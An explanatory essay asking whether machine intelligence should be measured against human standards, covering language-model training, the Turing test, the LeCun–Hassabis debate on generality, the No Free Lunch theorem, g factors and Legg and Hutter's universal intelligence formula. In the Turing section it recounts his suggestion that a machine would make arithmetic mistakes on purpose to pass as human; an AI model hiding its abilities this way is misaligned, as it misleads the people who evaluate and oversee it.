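# Should Machine Intelligence Be Judged by Human Standards?

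## What does it mean to judge a machine by a human standard?

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but nobody calls it generally intelligent, because it only does arithmetic. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks and situations, and people disagree about how wide the range must be and who should choose it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that most people expect every machine to be built for one limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, as a calculator is.

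A large language model is much harder to judge by a human standard. It is a neural network (a program of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain) that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The easy verdict on the calculator does not apply here, because the same system can draft a contract, explain a proof and write software, though it learned to do so in a way that no child learns.

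Some researchers hold that such systems already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI). People often define AGI as a machine that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks, which makes human performance the standard. Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, said in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that every current definition of intelligence rests on what we perceive as human intelligence, and that the "anything a human can do" version of AGI is not widely accepted. Whether humans are the right standard depends partly on how different these machines are from us.

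### How a language model is trained and used

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how a language model is trained. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing. Each word is entered as a list of numbers, which pass up through layers of simulated neurons, each layer transforming the results of the one below. The top layer produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose the missing word is "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of 5 per cent. A separate program uses a procedure called back-propagation to calculate how much each connection in the network contributed to the error, then adjusts the connections to make "deserved" slightly more probable. It repeats this for each stretch of text in a vast body of web pages, books and transcripts. The strengths of the connections are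 the model's weights, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion.

The weights of a trained model are hard to describe in everyday terms. They are whatever numbers made the model's predictions good, and predicting text well draws on grammar, many facts and some regularities of reasoning, all mixed together in the same numbers. They contain no table of facts or stored books, though a model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to understanding the world. The Yale Review essay contrasts Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks it does, with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that training on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

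After training a network to predict the next word, developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on conversations and instructions. They also pay people to pick the best of several replies, then use those choices to change the weights again. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), summarises a further stage for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, in which developers train the model on worked examples with the steps written out, then reward it for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics.

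Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so anything that was not in its training data (this morning's news, a company's accounts, the user's name) has to be in its current input, which has a maximum length. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a model will often continue the pattern correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects last only as long as the examples remain in the input. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next as more input, which can look like lasting memory to the user.

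People have no such division between a fixed store and a temporary one. A person who hears something interesting at lunch may remember it for life without being retrained. But no person comes close to the models' breadth of recall. In a 2023 talk, Geoffrey Hinton said that the models have far fewer connections than a brain yet know a thousand times as much as a human, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The thousand is probably a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

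Calculation is the odd case. A calculator has circuits that add. The designers of a language model set aside no part of it for adding, and the digits of a sum come out the way any other text does. Each pass through the layers also does a limited amount of work, so a long calculation may not fit into a single pass. One remedy is to have the model write out intermediate steps, which then become input for the passes that follow; Millière and Rathkopf compare a student who fails at a problem in her head and solves it with pen and paper. Another is to let the model hand the sum to an ordinary program. The superhuman arithmetic then belongs to that program, and one can argue about whether the model deserves the credit. (People use calculators too.)

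Speed was a known difference from the start. Turing estimated in 1950 that the parts of a machine comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster. Copying matters more, and it has no human counterpart. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, points out that thousands of identical copies of a network can each work through different data and then pool the results by averaging the changes to their weights. A person's knowledge dies with them unless they have taught it to someone, and teaching is slow. Brown also quotes Hinton as saying that whenever one model learns anything, all the others know it. That is true during training, when the copies share their weight changes, but not in ordinary use, where whatever one copy picks up from its input stays in that conversation.

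### Three things the standard can fix

Judging a machine by a human standard means using people as the reference for something. The most common mistake in arguments on this subject is about what that something is.

A human standard may specify which tasks a machine should do, how well it should do them, or how it should do them or learn to do them. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, took his list of tasks from the human labour market. He wanted machines that could do every job humans are paid to do, as Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) recall in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* A buyer of translation software might insist only that it translate as well as a professional translator, and have no view about what else it should do. Someone who requires a machine to learn language as a child does, from talk and play and far fewer words than any model's training text contains, is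 applying a human standard to how the machine learns.

Someone can accept a human standard for a machine's tasks, its level of performance or its way of working without accepting the other two. An employer who wants the accounts done will take the tasks and the level from people but care very little about how the machine does the work. A psychologist who builds a machine to understand children cares most that it works the way they do, and may be content if it performs worse than a toddler. Somebody else might find the human list of tasks too narrow because it leaves out work that nobody can do unaided, such as predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Such tasks also rule out a human standard for the level, because there is no human performance to match.

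The calculator shows that, of the three, the range of tasks decides an ordinary judgement. It beats the human level at arithmetic, and nobody objects that its circuits work in binary while a schoolchild carries the one, but it can do too little else to qualify. Dietrich and colleagues dismiss chess programs for the same reason. They also warn against too broad a definition: if general intelligence meant being able to compute anything computable, given enough time and memory, a laptop would qualify, even though somebody has to write its programs first.

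Critics of language models very often object to how the models learn. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that people seek out information, intervene in the world, have bodies and care what happens to them, and that a network trained to predict text does none of this. Critics can treat human-like learning as part of what general intelligence is, so that a machine without it fails by definition, however much it can do. Or they can treat its absence as evidence that a machine's range is narrower than it looks, because a system that learned only from text may break down in situations the text did not cover. Only the second claim can be tested, and many critics move between the two without saying so.

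### Turing's test and thinking that differs from ours

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit in one room and exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any field, from sonnets to chess. The game is the origin of the Turing test, which now usually takes a simpler form where the interrogator must tell a machine from a human.

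In terms of the three uses, the game's tasks come from human conversation. Its level is also human, and that level is a maximum as well as a minimum, because the machine must hide whatever it does better than a person. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose.

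Turing put few limits on how the machine could work. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique, including methods whose results the engineers themselves could not explain, although he then narrowed the field to digital computers. He suggested building a "child machine" and educating it, but only as a practical way to make a machine that would do well in the imitation game. He never made this a condition of passing, and he expected the schooling to differ from a child's.

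Turing also saw the main objection to his own test. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Likewise, a machine might fail the test even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but he set it aside because it need not trouble us if somebody can build a machine that plays the game well anyway.

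That reply treats passing the game as sufficient proof of thinking, so it does not cover a machine that thinks in its own way and fails. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the problem with a parable. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a flying machine only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers have a test for flying like a seagull, and French concluded that Turing similarly had a test for human intelligence.

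French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he doubted that any machine could pass without having lived as we do. His interrogator would ask how good a name "Flugly" is for a child's teddy bear, or for a glamorous film star, and compare the ratings with those of people she had polled the day before. The answers depend on thousands of half-conscious associations that people pick up by growing up among other people. Ten years later, French (2000) called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure general machine intelligence.

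The claim that the test is too hard is now less convincing, at least for short conversations, since *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that current systems can pass. French had a harder test in mind than a short exchange, but Turing's condition now seems to be met in roughly the form he gave it. By his reasoning, the objection that a machine might think differently from a person should no longer carry much weight. Jones and Bergen are more cautious and say their result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence. The earlier worry was that a machine might think and still fail, but now there is also doubt about whether passing shows intelligence.

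### From "human level" to "alien"

The field developed with humans as its target. According to Prospect's *Can machines think?* (2023), John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a workshop on machines that "think", planned for Dartmouth College the next year. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two other founders, preferred "complex information processing". Mitchell points out in The Yale Review that this name would have suggested nothing human. But the title of Simon and Newell's report on an early program, the General Problem Solver, described it as a program that simulates human thought. Dietrich and colleagues trace the same aim through half a century of large projects, and note that researchers mostly defined human intelligence by pointing to whatever most humans have.

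Different reasons for building human-level AI call for different standards. One reason that Dietrich and colleagues list is scientific, because a machine as smart as we are would teach us how we manage to be smart, but only if it does things the way we do. Another is economic. Machines could take over work that is dangerous, expensive or unpleasant, and for that they only need to get the right results. Both projects were called "human-level AI," and there was little need to choose between them while no machine was anywhere near the goal.

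Language models made the difference harder to ignore, and in 2023 two prominent researchers compared them to aliens. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review, wrote that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk with us in an eerily human way. He asked what kind of intelligence this was, if not human. Hinton told The Spectator, in *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, that it was as if aliens had landed and we had not noticed because "they speak very good English". He repeated the comparison in later lectures, including *Living with Alien Beings* at MIT.

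The word "alien" covers very different opinions. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton says that these alien beings understand language in much the same way as we do, but that they can survive the loss of their hardware and share what they learn. Murray Shanahan, who also calls the models exotic, means nearly the opposite. He writes on Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* page that they talk like us but are fundamentally not human-like, because they predict the next piece of text, while people and animals deal with a world of solid objects. Calling a model alien therefore doesn't settle whether a human standard fits. Sejnowski also compared the model to a mirror that takes on the persona of whoever is questioning it, as the Salk Institute (2023) reported. If he is right, a conversation with a model partly measures the questioner.

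### Two opposite biases

People who describe machines as alien are warning against what Millière and Rathkopf call anthropomorphic bias, which is crediting a system with human qualities without sufficient evidence. But the description can encourage what they call anthropocentric bias, which is applying human standards to a system without a reason for them, and so missing abilities that differ from ours.

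Anthropomorphic bias is the more familiar of the two, and fluent language encourages it. *If You Want to Understand AI, Get a Dog*, a psychologist's article in Hindustan Times, compares chatbots with dogs, which people bred over thousands of years to respond to us in ways we find easy to read. Dogs don't think as we do, even though their behaviour tempts us to conclude that they do. Similar behaviour can come from very different minds. Tests made for people can mislead us in a related way. Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that a bar exam is designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet. A pass probably shows that a human has some grasp of the law, but the same mark may mean something else for a model.

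To explain the opposite mistake, Millière and Rathkopf borrow the distinction between performance and competence from linguistics. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A student can do well without the competence by cheating, or do badly despite having it because of panic. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models look hard for other explanations when a model does well but rarely when it does badly, and instead take the failure as immediate proof that the ability is missing.

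Humans are the only undisputed case of thinking in language, and the models learned from human writing, so human abilities seem the obvious standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept that the investigation has to begin with those abilities, as a guide to what to look for, but they object to making them a requirement. On their account, a human standard is a bias only when nobody can give a reason for it. Whoever applies the standard therefore has to justify it, and how hard that is depends on the use. It is easy to say why an AI tutor should explain fractions as well as a good teacher does, but requiring it to have learned fractions the way the teacher did takes a further argument.

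## Is human intelligence itself general?

Defining AGI as a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks assumes that human intelligence is general. If it isn't, a machine could be called general while having only a narrow range of abilities.

Yann LeCun thinks human intelligence isn't general. Shortly before leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our feeling of being general is an illusion, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes human ability as a collection of specialised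 skills and argues that the field should stop treating it as the model of generality.

### The case that people are specialists

The case starts from evolution, which shaped people to survive in the physical world. Walking and seeing feel simple because we are so good at them, while chess and calculus feel hard because our ancestors didn't need them. For engineers, the order of difficulty was reversed. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but LeCun says that robots still can't do what any cat can. This reversal, known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that our sense of which tasks are hard reflects our own history more than the tasks themselves.

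Goldfeder and colleagues dispute two senses in which people might be called general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can already do a great many things. They object that this adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They respond that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since computers beat him easily and writing a program that does so is no longer difficult. They add that some animals find their way by echo, which people cannot do at a high level.

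The Carlsen example is about how well people play chess rather than the range of things they can learn. It is a good reason not to treat human performance as a ceiling, but chess is clearly within that range, and Carlsen learned it with a brain that evolved for something else. Echolocation is the better example because it concerns what the range includes.

Human intelligence may also look more general than it is because we cannot see our own gaps. In a lecture covered by Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun argued that our range looks complete to us because we cannot imagine the problems outside it. This is a fair warning, but it is hard to test, because nobody can list problems that nobody can think of. People do know about some of their gaps, though, such as their inability to predict protein shapes unaided.

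Goldfeder and colleagues want a definition of the goal of AI research to be achievable, consistent and measurable, and they find that the popular ones fail. Defining the goal as matching the breadth of a well-educated adult is inconsistent, they say, because it applies the word "general" to something narrow. Defining it as doing well in every computable environment is consistent, but not achievable with finite resources. OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is hard to measure because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

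Their replacement is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect specialists to get there sooner than generalists, and point to AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict protein structures. They think an AI that also had to fold laundry would probably predict them less well.

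The proposal keeps more of the human standard than its criticism of that standard suggests. The list of tasks still includes everything people can do, and the human level is still the one to beat. The proposal drops the idea that the list should end there, or that a machine should imitate people. It also leaves "useful" undefined, and most readers will take it to mean useful to humans.

A machine that could learn every human task and many others would count as general in the ordinary sense of the word. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* pointed out that LeCun himself expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most would call AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word. They reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that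 the belief that human intelligence is general has already led people to define AGI as an imitation of humans.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some critics of the word "general" also claim mathematical support. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, wrote in an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2018) that we know "for a fact" that general intelligence doesn't exist, because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same theorem to argue against claims of true generality in definitions.

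For example, suppose a learner has seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years and must predict its colour on each of the next two days, when it can only be blue or green. The two days can turn out in four ways, and the theorem gives all four the same weight, whatever happened before. The table shows how many days three learners get right.

| What happens | Predicts blue, blue | Predicts green, green | Predicts blue, green |
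|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue, green | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Green, blue | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Green, green | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the four worlds, each learner is right on one day out of two. On each day the sky is blue in two of the worlds and green in the other two, so any prediction is right in half of them. A cleverer learner or a longer record of blue skies would not improve this average. With *k* possible colours instead of two, every learner would be wrong, on average, on (*k* − 1)/*k* of the days it had not seen.

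*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) uses the example of a blue sky to expose the assumption behind the no free lunch result, that all possible worlds are equally likely. Under that assumption, the past carries no information about the future, and a green sky tomorrow is as probable as a blue one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for any real situation and objects that it would make general learning futile, contrary to all our experience.

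Nearly all the worlds in the average are also patternless. Seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 possible cases and 2<sup>128</sup> ways to label them (about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>). Most of those labellings follow no rule shorter than the full list of answers. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) gives a bound by which at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the list. Averaged over all labellings, a learner therefore gains nothing by preferring simple rules. But the same preference can do much better than chance if the true rule is less complex than the maximum, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains.

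The real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. The 2023 paper on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest description of something) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks happen to suit it. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert, who proved the theorem for learning from labelled examples, discusses how a learner's ability to generalise depends on how closely its assumptions match the real world.

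So every learner, including a person, needs assumptions. But the theorem cannot show that people are less general than we thought. It rules out generality over every conceivable problem, which few people ever meant by the word. On its measure, a physicist, an ant and a tossed coin all score one half, so the measure cannot be used to rank them.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests requiring only that an intelligence do well in almost all environments. This works only if we don't count every environment equally, since almost all of them are noise. We have to weight them by how likely they are or how much they matter to us, and someone has to choose those weights.

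Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more serious argument against generality, one that doesn't depend on averaging over impossible cases. A system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more, and in the limit it has almost none for any of them. But they concede that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share structure, and that it harms performance when they compete for the network's capacity. How much performance a system loses by taking on more tasks therefore depends on the tasks, and can be determined only by experiment.

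### Brains as general learners

Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it meets, but he says LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis calls a system general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares such a system to a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and describes the human brain as an approximate Turing machine.

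Goldfeder and colleagues deny the confusion and say that people are general in neither sense. They argue that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On the podcast, LeCun gave the example of chess, where a good player has to explore a branching tree of moves and replies, but people lack the speed and memory to search it widely.

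Hassabis's definition depends mostly on the words "given enough time". A program that only tried every possible rule in turn, keeping those that fitted the data, would also eventually learn anything computable. It would be useless, because learning could take longer than the age of the universe. A laptop could run it, so the objection of Dietrich and colleagues to overly broad definitions applies here too. Hassabis also counts AI foundation models (large models trained for many uses, including language models) as approximate Turing machines. If that is enough for generality, they already have it, and we cannot use his definition to identify what today's systems lack.

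Efficiency is therefore hard to leave out, as LeCun insists. But his own standard, the whole space of possible functions, has the same fault as the theorem, because it consists almost entirely of problems nobody will ever meet. Hassabis makes the stronger argument when he turns to what people have actually done. He finds it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. Although evolution can explain why we play chess badly compared with a computer, the fact that we play it at all is harder to explain if humans are narrow specialists.

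### Did people cross a threshold?

Some writers on AI risk go further than Hassabis. They believe that humans crossed a threshold of generality, because we can form new concepts without any evident limit. An engineer can't follow every molecule in a gas, but can design an engine using the concepts of pressure and temperature. These concepts have their own rules, and people can reason with them and use them to build further concepts. Someone who has just heard the rules of a new board game can also work out a few tactics before anyone moves a piece, whereas other animals, on this view, have to learn mostly by trial and reward.

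The argument again draws on computing, where a machine either can run any program, given enough memory, or cannot. Similarly, once a mind can model anything and use those models to plan, it can differ from other such minds only in speed and memory, and pen and paper can help with those. If this is right, "as general as a human" is a sensible definition after all, since there is no higher kind of generality.

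Critics point out that the threshold in computing is very low. Ordinary computers crossed it decades ago without becoming intelligent, so it can't be what makes people special. Human conscious reasoning is also weak by this standard, because few people can reliably follow more than a few dozen steps in their heads. People with brains of modern size also lived for thousands of years without writing or science. Defenders of the threshold say that a new ability takes time to show its effects. Critics instead attribute writing and science to knowledge that people built up and passed on, and they think human and animal minds differ in degree.

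It is hard to see what observation would settle whether human intelligence is general. The claim that we can form concepts without limit would be false if there were a concept we could never form, but we would not be able to say what that concept was. LeCun's argument about blind spots, which is an argument for the opposite view, has the same problem.

The history does raise the question of whether one person or humanity as a whole is supposed to be general. Hassabis's examples, from chess to airliners, are the work of many people over generations, and no single person could build a 747. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes people with computers, and people in organisations, as closer to general intelligence than any individual. Matching one well-educated adult would be a much easier test for a machine than matching humanity with its libraries and laboratories.

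### The g factor in people

Psychologists have used the term "general intelligence" for over a century, but in a different sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single quantity, the g factor, to explain the pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes g as a hidden factor that researchers infer from correlations between test scores.

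Researchers find the general intelligence factor, g, by giving many people a set of different tests and calculating how strongly each pair of tests correlates. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this sum typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation. The result is stable, because different sets of tests give g factors that correlate with each other above 0.95. The g factor also predicts education, health and performance at work.

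Researchers still dispute what causes the pattern and whether intelligence forms a single scale at all. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity from the theory that one mental capacity produces it. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. The tests might instead correlate because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them, or because a child's abilities help one another develop.

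We can use the word "intelligence" without settling whether human intelligence is general. The essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence to strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is true because he would beat her at many kinds of lifting, and we can say so without believing in an essence of strength.

On any of these accounts, g describes differences among people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, the correlations would vanish, and g with them, even if people could on average do just as much as before. Skills that nearly everyone has, such as understanding speech, add little to g for the same reason, however remarkable they are.

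A strong general factor also doesn't require a wide range of abilities. Krakauer cites evidence of g in mice, and nobody concludes that a mouse is a general intelligence. A set of pocket calculators could have a general factor too, if the better-made ones were faster at adding, dividing and taking square roots. Evidence of g therefore can't settle the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis about how much a human mind can learn to do.

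### The g factor in AI models

Researchers have begun to run the same analysis on AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of mental tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews two early attempts. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found several factors, of which the largest, comprehension, accounted for a third of the shared variation. The next year, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. They preferred to call what the tests measured "achievement", because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

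The newest studies mostly find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard of 421 model configurations, with each reasoning setting of a model counted separately. Among the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation the benchmarks shared.

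That is a stronger general factor than psychologists usually find in people, but the samples differ. Psychologists test people of similar age who were not designed to do well on the tests. Developers, as Krakauer notes, design each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and optimise them for known benchmarks. Newer models generally do better than older ones across the tests. A psychologist who tested children aged four to sixteen together would also find a very large general factor, but most of it would reflect differences in age.

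Several researchers have tried to remove this effect. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on the first factor. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The drop is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval that runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Krakauer made a similar correction for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, and the share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. One general factor remained in both studies, so release date doesn't fully explain it.

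Krakauer also reports that the factor has weakened as developers turned to "reasoning" models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on. The first group contained eight models and the second only four, which he admits is too few to confirm a change. When he added the models one at a time to a single sample, the share never fell below 90 per cent.

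The number of factors also depends on the tests that researchers choose. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and a single factor explained only 47 per cent of the variation and fitted the data badly. Three factors did much better. One of them, how strictly a model refuses requests, was almost unrelated to another, which came from a test of truthfulness and a test of questions that models should decline. The statistical method also affects the number of factors. Zhu cites a study that used looser rules for counting factors and extracted eight from 60 models and 44 benchmarks. In his own data, three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a plain average did, though this depended on the prediction method.

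A general factor can also exist among models whose abilities are very jagged, with some far above the human level and others far below it. If every model fails a test that children pass, the models' scores on that test are all the same, so they don't correlate with scores on other tests and the failure doesn't affect the factor.

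## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

An IQ score, like the g factor, only compares people with one another. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned it into a formula that does not mention humans.

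### Legg and Hutter's formula

An agent is anything that acts and takes in information, and an environment is whatever it deals with, such as a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The reward replaces instructions. Animal trainers use food in the same way, since they cannot explain to a rat what they want it to do. Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π as

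Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter only allow environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, including betting on coin tosses and playing chess, and Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe isn't one of them.

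*K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight. It halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a complexity of 11 bits counts half as much as one with 10.

The weights must be unequal, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same share of a finite total. Unequal weights also mean that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply. Legg and Hutter justify their particular weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An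 agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, so it has to guess among those that fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that favor the simple ones do well on average.

Intelligent agents may still do badly in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner pays you ten dollars every time you say "yes". After a dozen rounds, the intelligent answer is still "yes", even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive.

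The formula uses no human standard for the tasks, the level of performance or the way an agent works. The tasks are all the environments that a computer could simulate, and the scale has no mark for the human level. Legg and Hutter admit that they do not know how well people would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing what the senses deliver, so some learning algorithms might do better than people. An agent's score also does not depend on how it works. The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a gigantic table of ready-made answers could pass behavioural tests without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care, as long as the machine can solve a huge range of problems.

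In easy cases the formula gives sensible rankings. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards scores higher. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer could complete the calculations.

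### How the choice of language changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take pages in another. In Legg and Hutter's formula, an idealised computer called the reference machine serves as the language, and someone has to choose it.

Suppose agent A earns rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in the only three environments, and agent B earns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. In one language, the environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60, and B scores 0.10 + 0.125 + 0.1125, or about 0.34. In a second language, the third environment has a short description and the first has a long one, so B scores higher.

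| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned by A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | | |
| Reward earned by B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | | |
| Weight in the first language | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Weight in the second language | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

A is more intelligent than B in the first language and less intelligent in the second, although neither agent has done anything differently.

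A well-known theorem limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between two languages. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through a translator program, so switching languages lengthens the shortest description by at most the length of the translator. That hardly matters for a description millions of bits long, but each one-bit change in length doubles or halves the corresponding weight. In the example, no complexity changes by more than two bits, which is enough to multiply one weight by four, divide another by four and reverse the ranking.

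Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved how large the effect can be. It considers an environment in which one first move leads to full reward for ever and another leads to none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, an agent that makes the rewarded move scores above 0.999 and an agent that makes the unrewarded one scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do. All other environments share the remaining 0.1 per cent, as if their descriptions had become about ten bits longer.

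Leike and Hutter can push even AIXI to the bottom of the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale by choosing which move is rewarded. They also prove that for any behaviour a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some programming language puts it as close to the top as we like. Their abstract calls the measure "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter have no definition of "natural" that would exclude such languages, though they call their examples unnatural and one can argue that nobody would choose them. Markus Müller had earlier tried to define it by how easily each machine can simulate the others, but the stable set of probabilities he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard language would still leave someone to choose the standard. For now, people have to judge which languages are natural, and they will probably prefer those in which the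 situations they know are easy to describe. Human judgement may therefore still influence the weights in the formula, even though the formula includes no human score.

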